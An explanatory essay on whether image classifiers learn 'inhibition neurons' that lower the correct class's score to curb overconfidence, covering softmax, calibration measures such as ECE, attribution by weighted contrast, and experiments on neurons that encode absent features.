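# Inhibition neurons: do image classifiers learn units that lower the correct class to avoid overconfidence?

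## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and lorry. It computes these probabilities from the pixels using thousands of units called neurons, and training rather than a programmer determines what each neuron responds to. An inhibition neuron is one whose main effect on images of some class is to lower the network's score for that same class relative to the other classes. For example, an inhibition neuron for the cat class makes the answer "cat" less probable when the picture shows a cat.

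Training raises the probability that a network assigns to the correct class, so one would expect it to weaken any unit that lowers that probability. One hypothesis is that a network might still do better overall with such a unit because it limits the network's confidence, and the usual training objective penalises a confident error far more heavily than a hesitant one. No published study has established that image classifiers contain such units, let alone that they contain them for this reason. Testing the hypothesis requires precise definitions of its terms, which follow.

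### One image, from pixels to loss

A toy classifier with three classes (cat, dog and fox) receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron. For a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, "neuron" here means one channel, which is a single filter and its map of responses.

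After the last hidden layer the network holds a list of activations h_1, h_2 and so on, the final features. One more layer, the last linear layer, turns them into a raw score for each class:

z_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ki · h_i

Here w_ki is the weight from neuron i to class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. The raw score z_k is the logit of class k. The correct-class logit is the logit of the image's labeled class, in this case "cat".

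Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax then gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, relies on this property. A neuron that lowered all three logits by one would therefore not change the probabilities, which is why the definition of an inhibition neuron includes the words "relative to the other classes".

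Training also uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answer was. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. With 84% on "cat", the correct class, the loss is 0.17. If a neuron lowers the cat logit by one and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability of "cat" falls to 67% and the loss rises to 0.41. Lowering the correct-class logit raises the loss on any single labelled image, because the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is p_correct − 1, which is negative whenever the probability is below one.

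Training minimises the loss over many images with one shared set of weights, so a unit that raises the loss on this cat may lower it by more on a fox that the network was about to call a cat. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate the standard result that expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If only two thirds of the images that the network can't distinguish from this one are cats, then 67% is the best prediction available and 84% is too high. A unit that lowers the correct class could therefore reduce the overall loss, but it does not follow that training produces one.

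### Calibration, and how to measure it

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. The classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 are right, it is overconfident on those predictions by 15 percentage points. If 97 were right, it would be underconfident by 7 points. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes how overconfidence can matter in medical imaging, where a physician reviews the images on which the model has low confidence, so confident errors go unreviewed.

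The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Because ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, it can be large even when average confidence equals accuracy. Add to the 100 predictions above another 100 made at 60% confidence, of which 75 are again right. Average confidence and accuracy over the whole set are both 75%, but the ECE is 15% because the network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. The ECE alone does not show which bin is overconfident.

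Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *V-ECE* that the binned ECE also depends on the number and placement of the bins and tends to be too high, even coming out positive for a perfectly calibrated model. They propose an estimator that needs no bins and can split the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Most work on image classifiers still reports the binned ECE, so small differences between published values deserve little weight.

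ECE as described also measures only the calibration of the top class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of methods for correcting calibration, distinguishes this from full calibration, which requires the entire list of probabilities to match the frequencies of the labels. A network could have a low ECE while being overconfident when it predicts cats and underconfident when it predicts lorries, because the two errors can cancel inside a bin. Since an inhibition neuron acts on a particular class, a single ECE for the whole network might not reflect its effect.

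The most common correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling. It divides every logit of the trained network by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on images held back from training. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates them on the top class. With T = 2, the toy logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "cat" drops from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A fitted temperature above 1 indicates that the network was overconfident overall, and one below 1 indicates that it was underconfident.

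### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Much of the present interest in overconfidence goes back to the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which measured calibration in then state-of-the-art convolutional networks and found that their confidence far exceeded their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85% on the same data but was much less accurate. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%.

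Their explanation for overconfidence is that a large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in those answers. The loss on new images then rises even as accuracy on them improves. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising. Greater depth and width went with worse calibration, as did batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training) and weaker penalties on large weights, although the authors did not claim that these caused it. Memorising the training set may not fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work in which some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, are overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

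This is a difficulty for the idea that networks learn units to limit their confidence. If a network makes almost no errors on its training images, such a unit can prevent almost no training loss, and it slightly raises the loss on every image where it lowers the correct class. The networks of 2017 were overconfident whatever units they contained, so nobody can infer that they had inhibition neurons from good calibration. Such neurons might still exist, since they could form earlier in training or reduce an overconfidence that would otherwise have been worse.

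Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own multiplier instead of one shared temperature, and the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. The remaining overconfidence was therefore general and hardly specific to particular classes. This doesn't settle much about inhibition neurons, because the result is equally consistent with such neurons having already corrected class-specific overconfidence during training and with there being no such neurons.

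### How well calibrated classifiers are now

Image classifiers can no longer all be assumed to be overconfident, though some still appear to be severely so. Ullah and Khojasteh report a median top-class probability above 0.99999 for a ResNet trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 benchmark, and 0.994 for one trained on CIFAR-100. These figures measure confidence, and judging calibration would also require the networks' accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 network, the median gap between the highest logit and the runner-up was 5.5. If there were only one rival class, lowering the leading logit by one unit at that gap would reduce its probability only from 99.6% to 98.9%. A neuron would therefore need a fairly large effect, or many others acting with it, to make such a network noticeably less confident about a typical image.

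Other classifiers are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared six models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The older designs tended to be overconfident, but three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were less confident than their accuracy warranted. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

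Training recipes are the most obvious possible cause of underconfidence. Many current recipes use mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, or CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, along with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class somewhat below 100%. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls quickly as mixup gets stronger, until the network is underconfident. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) finds that a milder version of this effect helps small networks that learn from a larger one's outputs, where mixup reduces overconfidence and lowers the ECE. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used label smoothing on two networks that sort brain scans by tumour type. Both were mildly underconfident,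 with an average fitted temperature of 0.62. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, trained their models with mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and an additional loss term for calibration, and also describe them as underconfident before correction.

| Source | Network and images | Direction of error | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
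|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | overconfident | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer, ImageNet | overconfident | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | underconfident | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Sharma | Vision Transformer, brain scans | underconfident | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Sharma | ResNet-50, brain scans | underconfident | 7.2% | 1.6% |

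Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which they say could be architecture, the scale of pretraining or the training recipe. Their other experiments give reason not to treat overconfidence as a fixed trait of a network. When they corrupted the ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other distortions, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the calibration of the underconfident models improved.

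Anyone who claims to have found an inhibition neuron in a classifier has to say how the classifier was trained and on which images, if any, it is overconfident. If the network is already underconfident on some images, preventing overconfidence can hardly explain why a unit that lowers the correct class on them is useful. Training toward targets below full certainty would also directly favor such a unit, even if the network had no need to guard against its own errors.

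### The word "inhibition"

In the brain, an inhibitory neuron generally dampens every cell it sends signals to. An artificial neuron can have both positive and negative output weights, so a unit that lowers the score for "cat" may raise the score for "dog" at the same time.

"Inhibition neuron" is not an established term in research on image classifiers, where "inhibition" usually refers to other mechanisms. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) uses the word for layers modelled on the visual system, such as one in the early network AlexNet that lets strong responses suppress weaker ones nearby. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses it for negative connections that keep a unit from firing at the wrong thing. The 2024 paper also describes a kind of inhibition that requires no special neuron. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to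 one, so anything that raises the logit for "dog" lowers the probability of "cat", even if the cat logit doesn't change. The well-studied units that regulate confidence, including entropy neurons, come from language models.

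## What it means for a neuron to lower the correct answer

A neuron j in the final feature layer adds w_kj · a_j to the logit of class k, where w_kj is its output weight to that class and a_j is its activation. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.5 to "cat" lowers the cat logit by 1. A neuron in an earlier layer has no direct weight to the class, so the slope of logit k with respect to a_j takes the place of w_kj. This slope depends on the later layers and changes from image to image.

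The sign of a neuron's weight to the correct class does not determine whether the neuron lowers the correct answer. A neuron can reduce the probability of the correct class even if its weight to that class is positive, and a neuron with a negative weight can leave the probability unchanged.

### Why the logit alone does not settle it

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change softmax's output, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels (*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, 2023). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this numerically to within rounding error.

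Adding the same number to all of a neuron's output weights doesn't change any prediction, so the sign of a single weight means nothing by itself.

Take a photograph of a cat for which the network, with one neuron switched off, computes logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax gives "cat" 93.6%. Now switch the neuron on and let it add three numbers to the three logits:

- If it adds (−1, 0, 0), the logits become (3, 1, 0) and "cat" falls to 84.4%.
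- If it adds (0, +1, +1), they become (4, 2, 1) and "cat" again falls to 84.4%. The match is exact, because these logits are the previous ones plus one.
- If it adds (−1, −1, −1), nothing changes.
- If it adds (+1, +3, 0), the cat logit rises to 5, but the dog logit rises to 4, and "cat" falls to 72.7%.

Researchers who visualise the features a network responds to have long had to distinguish a class's logit from its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes generating an image that maximises the logit, because lowering the other classes' logits also raises the probability. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares the two quantities on a photograph of elephants, where the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of evidence for the three logits looked alike, since the same features support all three classes. The maps for the probabilities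 differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the classes.

### The slope of the log-probability

A better measure starts from the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is minus the cross-entropy loss. Writing y for the correct class:

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A small increase in z_y raises log p_y at the rate 1 − p_y, and a small increase in a rival's logit z_k lowers it at the rate p_k. Both rates follow from the softmax derivatives in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026). Multiplying each rate by the neuron's weight to that class and adding up gives

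∂ log p_y / ∂a_j = w_yj − Σ_k p_k · w_kj

The sum on the right is the average of the neuron's output weights, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. If the neuron's weight to the correct class is below that average, firing slightly more lowers the correct class's probability. Adding a constant to all the weights raises both terms equally and leaves the measure unchanged, as it should.

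For the neuron that adds (+1, +3, 0), the average weight is 0.936 × 1 + 0.047 × 3, or about 1.076. The weight to "cat" is 1, so the slope is −0.076.

A slope describes only a small change, however. The neuron that adds (−1, 0, 0) has a slope of −0.064, but its full contribution lowers log p_y by 0.104, because the slope steepens as "cat" loses probability. In general, for neurons in the final features, log p_y curves downward as the activation grows, so the starting slope makes an increase in activation look better for the correct class than it is. The slope can even have the wrong sign. A neuron that adds (+1, 0, +3) has a starting slope of +0.012, but its full contribution lowers the probability of "cat" from 93.6% to 86.7%. It is safer to compare the probability at the neuron's actual activation with the probability at a fixed reference activation.

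One can also rewrite the slope as

(1 − p_y) · (w_yj − Σ_{k≠y} α_k · w_kj)

where α_k is rival k's share of the probability that the correct class does not have. In the example the dog's share is 73% and the fox's 27%. The bracket compares the neuron's weight to the correct class with its average weight to the rivals, and the likeliest rivals count most. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed this bracket, which they call the weighted contrast, as a way of explaining image classifiers. They proved that it's equivalent to explaining the probability instead of the logit.

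The factor in front, 1 − p_y, shrinks as the network becomes more confident. At 93.6% it is 0.064. In the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, whose median top-class probability was above 0.99999, it would be below 0.00001 on a typical image that the network gets right. A neuron could greatly lower the correct class's logit there while barely changing its log-probability. The bracket alone, without this factor, is the slope of the log-odds, log(p_y / (1 − p_y)). Adding (−1, 0, 0) lowers the log-odds of "cat" by exactly one, whether the network starts at 50% or at 99.9%.

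### Does the difference matter in real classifiers?

The choice between the logit and the weighted contrast matters when explaining whole images. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network assigned an image of a black-footed albatross a probability of 22% for the correct class and 73% for northern fulmar. They used GradCAM, which marks the image regions that count for or against a class, to find and blur the evidence against "albatross", which should raise that class's probability. When they chose regions by the albatross logit, the probability fell below 5%, because much of the bird supported both classes but supported "fulmar" more. It rose to 84% when they used the weighted contrast instead.

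Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. Across nine ImageNet networks, small pixel changes guided by the logit raised the logit, while changes guided by the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested a network trained on bird photographs, blurring everything except the regions that counted against its top class. That class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability fell from 71% to 43% with logit-based GradCAM, and to 27% with the weighted version. They reproduced the numerical pattern but not the look of the original heatmaps.

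These experiments concern image regions rather than single neurons, but the same algebra applies to both. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a classifier altered to add the same amount to every logit. The change badly distorted its heatmaps based on logits but left its predictions and its heatmaps based on probabilities unchanged. A search for inhibition neurons that used only the correct-class logit could go wrong in the same way.

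### Four effects that are easy to confuse

| Effect | Added to (cat, dog, fox) | New logits | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | 93.6% |
| Lowering one class | (−1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 84.4% |
| Raising all its rivals | (0, +1, +1) | (4, 2, 1) | 84.4% |
| Raising one rival | (0, +1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 86.7% |
| Shifting all logits | (−1, −1, −1) | (3, 0, −1) | 93.6% |
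| Shrinking all logits by half | (−2, −0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | 73.6% |

Lowering the logit of the correct class has the same effect on the network's predictions as raising every other logit by the same amount, so the predictions can't show which of the two a neuron does. Raising only one other class has a different effect. For example, raising "dog" leaves the odds of "cat" against "fox" unchanged, whereas lowering "cat" cuts its odds against every other class by the same factor. With only two classes, lowering one is equivalent to raising the other.

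Shrinking the logits pulls them all towards each other, as temperature scaling does. It lowers the probability of "cat" here only because "cat" has the highest logit. If the photograph had shown a fox, halving the same logits would have raised the probability of the correct answer from 1.7% to 10%. To halve the logits, a neuron must add different numbers for every image, so a neuron that adds to the logits in fixed proportions can't do this in general, though one that acts through a normalisation step can.

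### Negative weights are everywhere

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs' snouts, with weights of +2 to "dog" and −1 to both "cat" and "fox". It lowers the score for "cat" on pictures of dogs, where "cat" is wrong. For mathematical reasons, almost every neuron in the final features lowers some class in this way.

For one image, the slope of the loss with respect to w_kj is (p_k − 1) · a_j if k is the correct class and p_k · a_j if it is not. Since the probabilities add up to one, these slopes add up to zero across the classes. A step of plain gradient descent therefore raises some of a neuron's output weights and lowers others without changing their sum. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that these sums, one for each feature, are the only independent quantities that gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves in a softmax layer.

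Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, then draws the sum of each neuron's weights to the classes towards zero. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived the exponential rate of this decline and confirmed it in VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Weights that add up to zero can't all be positive. This argument doesn't apply to optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. But subtracting a neuron's average weight from all its weights never changes a prediction, and it gives any neuron with unequal weights a negative weight to at least one class.

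The definition of an inhibition neuron has to require both that the neuron has a negative weight to a class and that it fires on images of that class. Nearly every neuron has a negative weight to some class, so the weight alone would make nearly all of them inhibition neurons.

Language models contain units that meet a similar requirement. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a related set of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model predicts), such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the suppressed set. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that over 80% of neurons that detect particular tokens suppress the tokens that trigger them. However, the trigger is a token already in the text and the correct answer is the next one,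 so most of this suppression does not necessarily lower the correct answer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives a further reason to examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds. Its six case studies are all of neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, yet the relation between activation and output is different in each.

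### A fixed class or the leading class

The same activation of a neuron can lower the correct answer on one image and raise it on another, because the neuron doesn't receive the label as input. The label is used only to compute the loss during training. The neuron fires in response to certain features of the image, and a fox photographed from an odd angle may share those features with a cat. If that fox produced the same logits of 4, 1 and 0, a neuron adding (−1, 0, 0) would raise the probability of the correct answer from 1.7% to 4.2%.

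Without the label, such a unit could lower one fixed class, say "cat", whenever the picture has cat-like features (class-specific inhibition). Or it could lower whichever class is currently ahead, such as "cat" on one image and "lorry" on the next (leading-class inhibition).

A single neuron in the final features can hardly perform leading-class inhibition, because its contribution to the logits is always its activation times a fixed list of weights. If its activation can't go below zero, as in most convolutional classifiers, a neuron that lowers "cat" relative to "dog" on one image can never do the reverse on another. Leading-class inhibition would require a group of neurons with different targets, an earlier neuron whose effect the later layers redirect, or something that shrinks all the logits together.

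The clearest known case is an attention head rather than a neuron. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the language model GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's score if earlier layers already predict that token and it has appeared before in the text. Which token it lowers depends on the text, because an attention head's output depends on the tokens it draws from. The head also comes late enough in the model to receive the earlier prediction as input. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which a similar head does not receive the output of the head it opposes. The similar head still seems to adjust the other head's output slightly, but it is harder to argue that it corrects an error already made.

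### A working definition

Since the term has no settled use for image classifiers, any definition is a stipulation. A neuron is an inhibition neuron for class y if, on a stated set of images of that class, its activation is usually above a stated comparison value and the main effect of this difference is to lower y. Each part needs fixing in advance:

- **The class.** This may be one class or a named group, such as all the dog breeds in ImageNet, in which case p_y is the group's total probability.
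- **The images.** All of them carry the label y. One must also say whether they come from the training set and whether they include images that the network gets wrong.
- **The comparison value.** This might be zero or the neuron's average over all images. A neuron that fires equally on every picture and lowers "cat" counts as inhibitory against the first and has no effect against the second.
- **The main effect.** Moving the activation from the comparison value to its actual value must lower the log-odds of y on average and on most of the images. In addition, once one subtracts the average change across all the logits, the change for y must be negative and at least as large in size as the change for any other class. The neurons that add (−1, 0, 0) and (0, +1, +1) pass for "cat". The one that adds (+1, +3, 0) fails, although it lowers "cat" more than either, because its largest effect is to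 raise "dog". A unit that lowers whichever class is ahead counts separately, as leading-class inhibition.

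## Neurons that count evidence against a class

A neuron may lower the correct class's score because it detects a feature that usually belongs to a different class. For example, Leonbergers are large brown dogs with dark faces, while Border Collies are smaller and mostly black and white. A neuron that responds to Leonberger faces should lower the score for "Border Collie", because dogs with such faces are rarely Border Collies. But if bad lighting makes a Border Collie's face look like a Leonberger's, the neuron fires and lowers the score of the correct class. Apart from avoiding overconfidence, this is probably the most common reason a neuron lowers the correct class's score.

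### How a neuron responds to something missing

The suppression can also happen before the last layer. A neuron that supports "Border Collie" may have a negative weight from a detector of Leonberger faces, so it fires most when the picture contains collie features and no Leonberger ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence, and say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept to that image lowers the neuron's activation. A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts.

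The mechanism needs a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a source of positive drive. For example:

a = max(0, c − 1.5 · l)

Here c is the activation of a detector for Border Collie coats, and l is the activation of a detector for Leonberger faces. With c = 2 and l = 0, the neuron's activation is 2. If a Leonberger face raises l to 1, the activation falls to 0.5. But if c is 0, the activation is 0 whatever the value of l, so the neuron can't detect that the face is missing. In this example the positive input comes from another concept, but it can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant bias.

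Some biological neurons seem to work similarly. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues found many neurons in macaque visual cortex with a raised baseline firing rate, which one visual feature increases and another decreases (*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, 2026). The raised baseline has the same role as the positive drive.

Networks also need negative weights for a more general reason. If a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower an activation anywhere in the network. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that such networks are not universal approximators, which means they cannot approximate some functions, however large the networks are.

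### A network trained to spot a green pixel

To see whether training produces encoded absences, Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to distinguish images with one green pixel from images with none. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, so only the green pixel carried information about the class. The network had two hidden channels, two outputs and no bias terms. After training, one channel responded to green and the other to red and blue.

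The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel, which matches the mechanism above. On average, its logit was positive when the green pixel was missing and negative when it was present. Training did not always succeed, and the reported results come from the best of five runs, so the experiment shows that training can produce an encoded absence but not how often it does.

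The output for "green pixel" had the opposite pattern of weights, so the red-blue channel lowered it. Every image in the "green pixel" class contained red or blue pixels, so the channel lowered the correct class on all of them and raised the other class. With zero activation as the baseline, the channel meets the working definition of an inhibition neuron.

Nothing suggests that this channel protects the network from overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that it substitutes for the missing bias terms by pushing the output towards "no green pixel" on every image, and that the green channel outweighs it when a green pixel is present. If one compares the channel's activation with its average over all images, the effect disappears on average, because both classes contain equally many red and blue pixels. A unit that lowers the correct class on nearly every image may simply be setting a threshold.

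### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues then tested three networks trained on ImageNet. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of small squares called tokens. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a square patch from another photograph, 48 pixels wide, into a random corner of each image. Some patches were random, and others were among those that activated the neuron most or least. The random patches show how much pasting any patch changes the neuron's activation.

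| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the average activation far more than random patches did in the two convolutional networks, and somewhat more in the Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer's figures are not comparable with the others because they are the lowest activation among the tokens rather than an average over the image.

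The difference between least activating and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of the 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These results are not very surprising, because half of the weights in a typical network are negative, as *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports. Searching a large collection of photographs for the patch that a neuron responds to least will nearly always turn up something that lowers its activation, but the network does not necessarily use the absence of that patch.

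With patches 64 pixels wide, the average activation for VGG19 fell to −0.38. An average can be negative only if the values were recorded before the ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Part of the drop could therefore come from negative responses in the corner where the patch sits, which the ReLU would set to zero before they reached the next layer.

A further experiment addressed this by measuring how often predictions changed. It took each validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that contributed most, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the prediction on 84% of images, against 8% with random patches. However, a patch showing a Leonberger can also raise the "Leonberger" score directly. When activations were prevented from rising above their values on the original image, the least activating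 patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random ones 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore does affect predictions, but most of the changes also needed the new evidence from the patches. The paper calls the 8.2% a conservative estimate, since the patches were chosen using only one channel per image.

### Earlier layers and logical NOTs

Hesse and colleagues also found suppression in earlier layers of ResNet-50, though its strength varied. In the first of the network's four blocks, the average fell from 0.07 with random patches to 0.02 with the least activating patches, a drop of about 70%. The proportional drop was much smaller in the second block (about 16%, from 0.45 to 0.38) and the third (25%, from 0.24 to 0.18). They suggest that the absence of low-level patterns is informative in early layers, while the middle layers mostly build features from what is present. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues,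 2020) had already traced negative connections that inhibit particular units in small circuits of a vision network, but Hesse and colleagues regard those findings as anecdotal.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas described neurons with logical expressions of the form "A and not B". They marked where a neuron fires strongly and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best overlaps with those regions. A neuron can fit such a description without being inhibited by B. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs' fur may never fire on water because water has no fur, and "fur and not water" would fit it well. Showing that a concept suppresses a neuron requires adding the concept and measuring the effect. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that these expressions excluded, the average for the relevant VGG19 channels was 2.51, compared with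 2.53 for random patches.

### Related breeds and unusual backgrounds

Hesse and colleagues took ResNet-50 channels that were important for a particular class and compared the image patches that activated them most and least. They report a recurring pattern: features of closely related classes suppress channels that respond to features of one class. For example, one channel that supports "Border Collie" has low activation on patches showing Leonbergers. They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because ImageNet has so many classes that a random patch would rarely come from a related one.

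The evidence for this pattern is qualitative. The paper shows three channels and doesn't count how many others follow it. For each channel, three of the eight least activating patches were picked by hand to make the pictures easier to interpret. The full sets for two of the channels contain several different concepts.

The selection of important channels would also have excluded any neuron whose main effect is to lower the score of the correct class. The authors counted a channel as important only if it contributed at least 5% of the total evidence for its class, and they discarded negative contributions, so they selected channels that raise that score.

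*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* gives a rival account of negative weights, concluding that they encode context. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce removed either the positive or the negative inputs to a unit in networks trained on ImageNet, then visualised the features it responded to. Removing positive inputs disrupted the structure of objects, while removing negative inputs mainly altered background textures.

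The two accounts are compatible, since Leonbergers and snowy backgrounds could both count against "Border Collie". But under the second account, a neuron could lower the correct class in more cases, such as when an ordinary Border Collie is photographed in a place where the training images rarely showed one.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* addresses a problem that the ReLU creates for studying negative weights. If an image only inhibits a neuron, the ReLU turns the negative sum into zero, the same output as for an unrelated image. Inhibition changes the output only when there is excitation to cancel. The paper therefore proposes studying "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time, and splitting each one into its excitatory and inhibitory parts. A Border Collie with a Leonberger's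 face would be such an image for the neuron in the formula above. Hesse and colleagues searched for the patches with the lowest activation before the ReLU, but they then pasted these patches into highly activating photographs, so their images also both excite and inhibit the neuron.

The paper also notes that interference between features produces the same pattern of positive and negative contributions as a maximally tense image. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated features. A neuron might therefore lower the "Border Collie" score on a picture of that breed because a fence in the background shares the neuron with an unrelated feature. A map of which parts of the picture raise and lower the score can't distinguish this interference from real evidence against the class.

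In their abstract on inhibitory feature surrounds, Hamblin and colleagues propose that inhibition makes neurons selective by keeping them from firing on patterns that resemble their preferred one. They report testing this by removing inhibitory connections, but give no figures. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned AlexNet, an early convolutional network, down to the connections needed for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. The resulting circuits required 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. They also changed how they distributed the pruning across layers, so the balance alone may not explain the result, but the result still fits the view that negative connections help a network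 recognise a category.

### Is ruling out a rival already a form of calibration?

Suppose a set of photographs contains equal numbers of Border Collies and Leonbergers, and a network gives each breed a probability of 50% on every picture. Suppose the network then gains a neuron that fires on 80% of the Leonbergers and 10% of the Border Collies. When the neuron fires, eight out of nine dogs are Leonbergers, so the best probability for "Border Collie" is 11%. When it does not fire, the best probability is 82%. If the network uses these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 50% to 85% and its average cross-entropy loss falls from 0.69 to 0.42.

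On one in ten Border Collies, the neuron lowers the probability of the correct class from 50% to 11%. It is not an inhibition neuron for Border Collies in general, because the working definition requires it to fire on most of them. If a researcher studied only the Border Collies that the network gets wrong, however, the neuron would fire on every one and qualify. A search restricted to misclassified images would therefore find many ordinary detectors of rival classes.

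Such a neuron arguably already calibrates the network. If the rest of the network, instead of being undecided, gave 90% to "Border Collie" on all the pictures where the neuron fires, it would be badly overconfident without the neuron, because only one in nine of these dogs is a Border Collie. The neuron would lower that probability, bringing it closer to the true frequency. The loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so training can reward the neuron both for the information it adds and for the overconfidence it removes, and the two look the same in the weights.

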